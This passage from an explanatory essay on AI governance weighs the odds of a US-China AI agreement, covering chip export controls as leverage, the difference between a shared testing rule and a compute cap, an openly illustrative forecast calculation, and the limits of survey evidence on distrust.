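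The threat could work, but only if China believes the United States would ease the pressure once it had a deal. Chinese leaders might instead conclude that the controls will stay whatever they sign, and put more money into making their own chips. The threat also doesn't make the United States more willing to accept a limit. Trump has said the United States opposes global rules that could stifle AI, and a president who doesn't want a limit won't use chip controls to get one. Goldstein and Salib's proposal is therefore more useful to a forecaster who already expects the US government to be alarmed about AI than to one who doubts it will be.

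The odds also depend on what the deal must contain. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judged just before the September summit that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds more common ground than the rivalry suggests. Its examples include the Shanghai AI Lab, which requires tests for extreme dangers before it releases a model. Similar testing practices would make a shared testing rule easier to negotiate, but they would help much less with a compute cap, which would require both countries to give up models they want to build.

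If the hopeful forecaster from the first table were thinking of a binding rule on testing, she might put both willingness and the chance of concluding a deal at 70%. With the need still at 80%, her forecast would be 39%, about twice her earlier one. These numbers are again invented, but two people who seem to disagree sharply about whether Washington and Beijing can trust each other may just be thinking of different agreements.

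The surveys can't show how much distrust lowers anyone's treaty forecast. CFR came closest by asking the same people about the effect of a US-China conflict and the likelihood of a treaty, but the published results don't compare the two answers. The 2023 forecast explicitly lists American distrust of China and disputes over inspections among the reasons for doubting that talks would succeed, but those are one researcher's reasons. The rest of the case that distrust lowers forecasts comes from arguments like those of Chatham House and Wagman.
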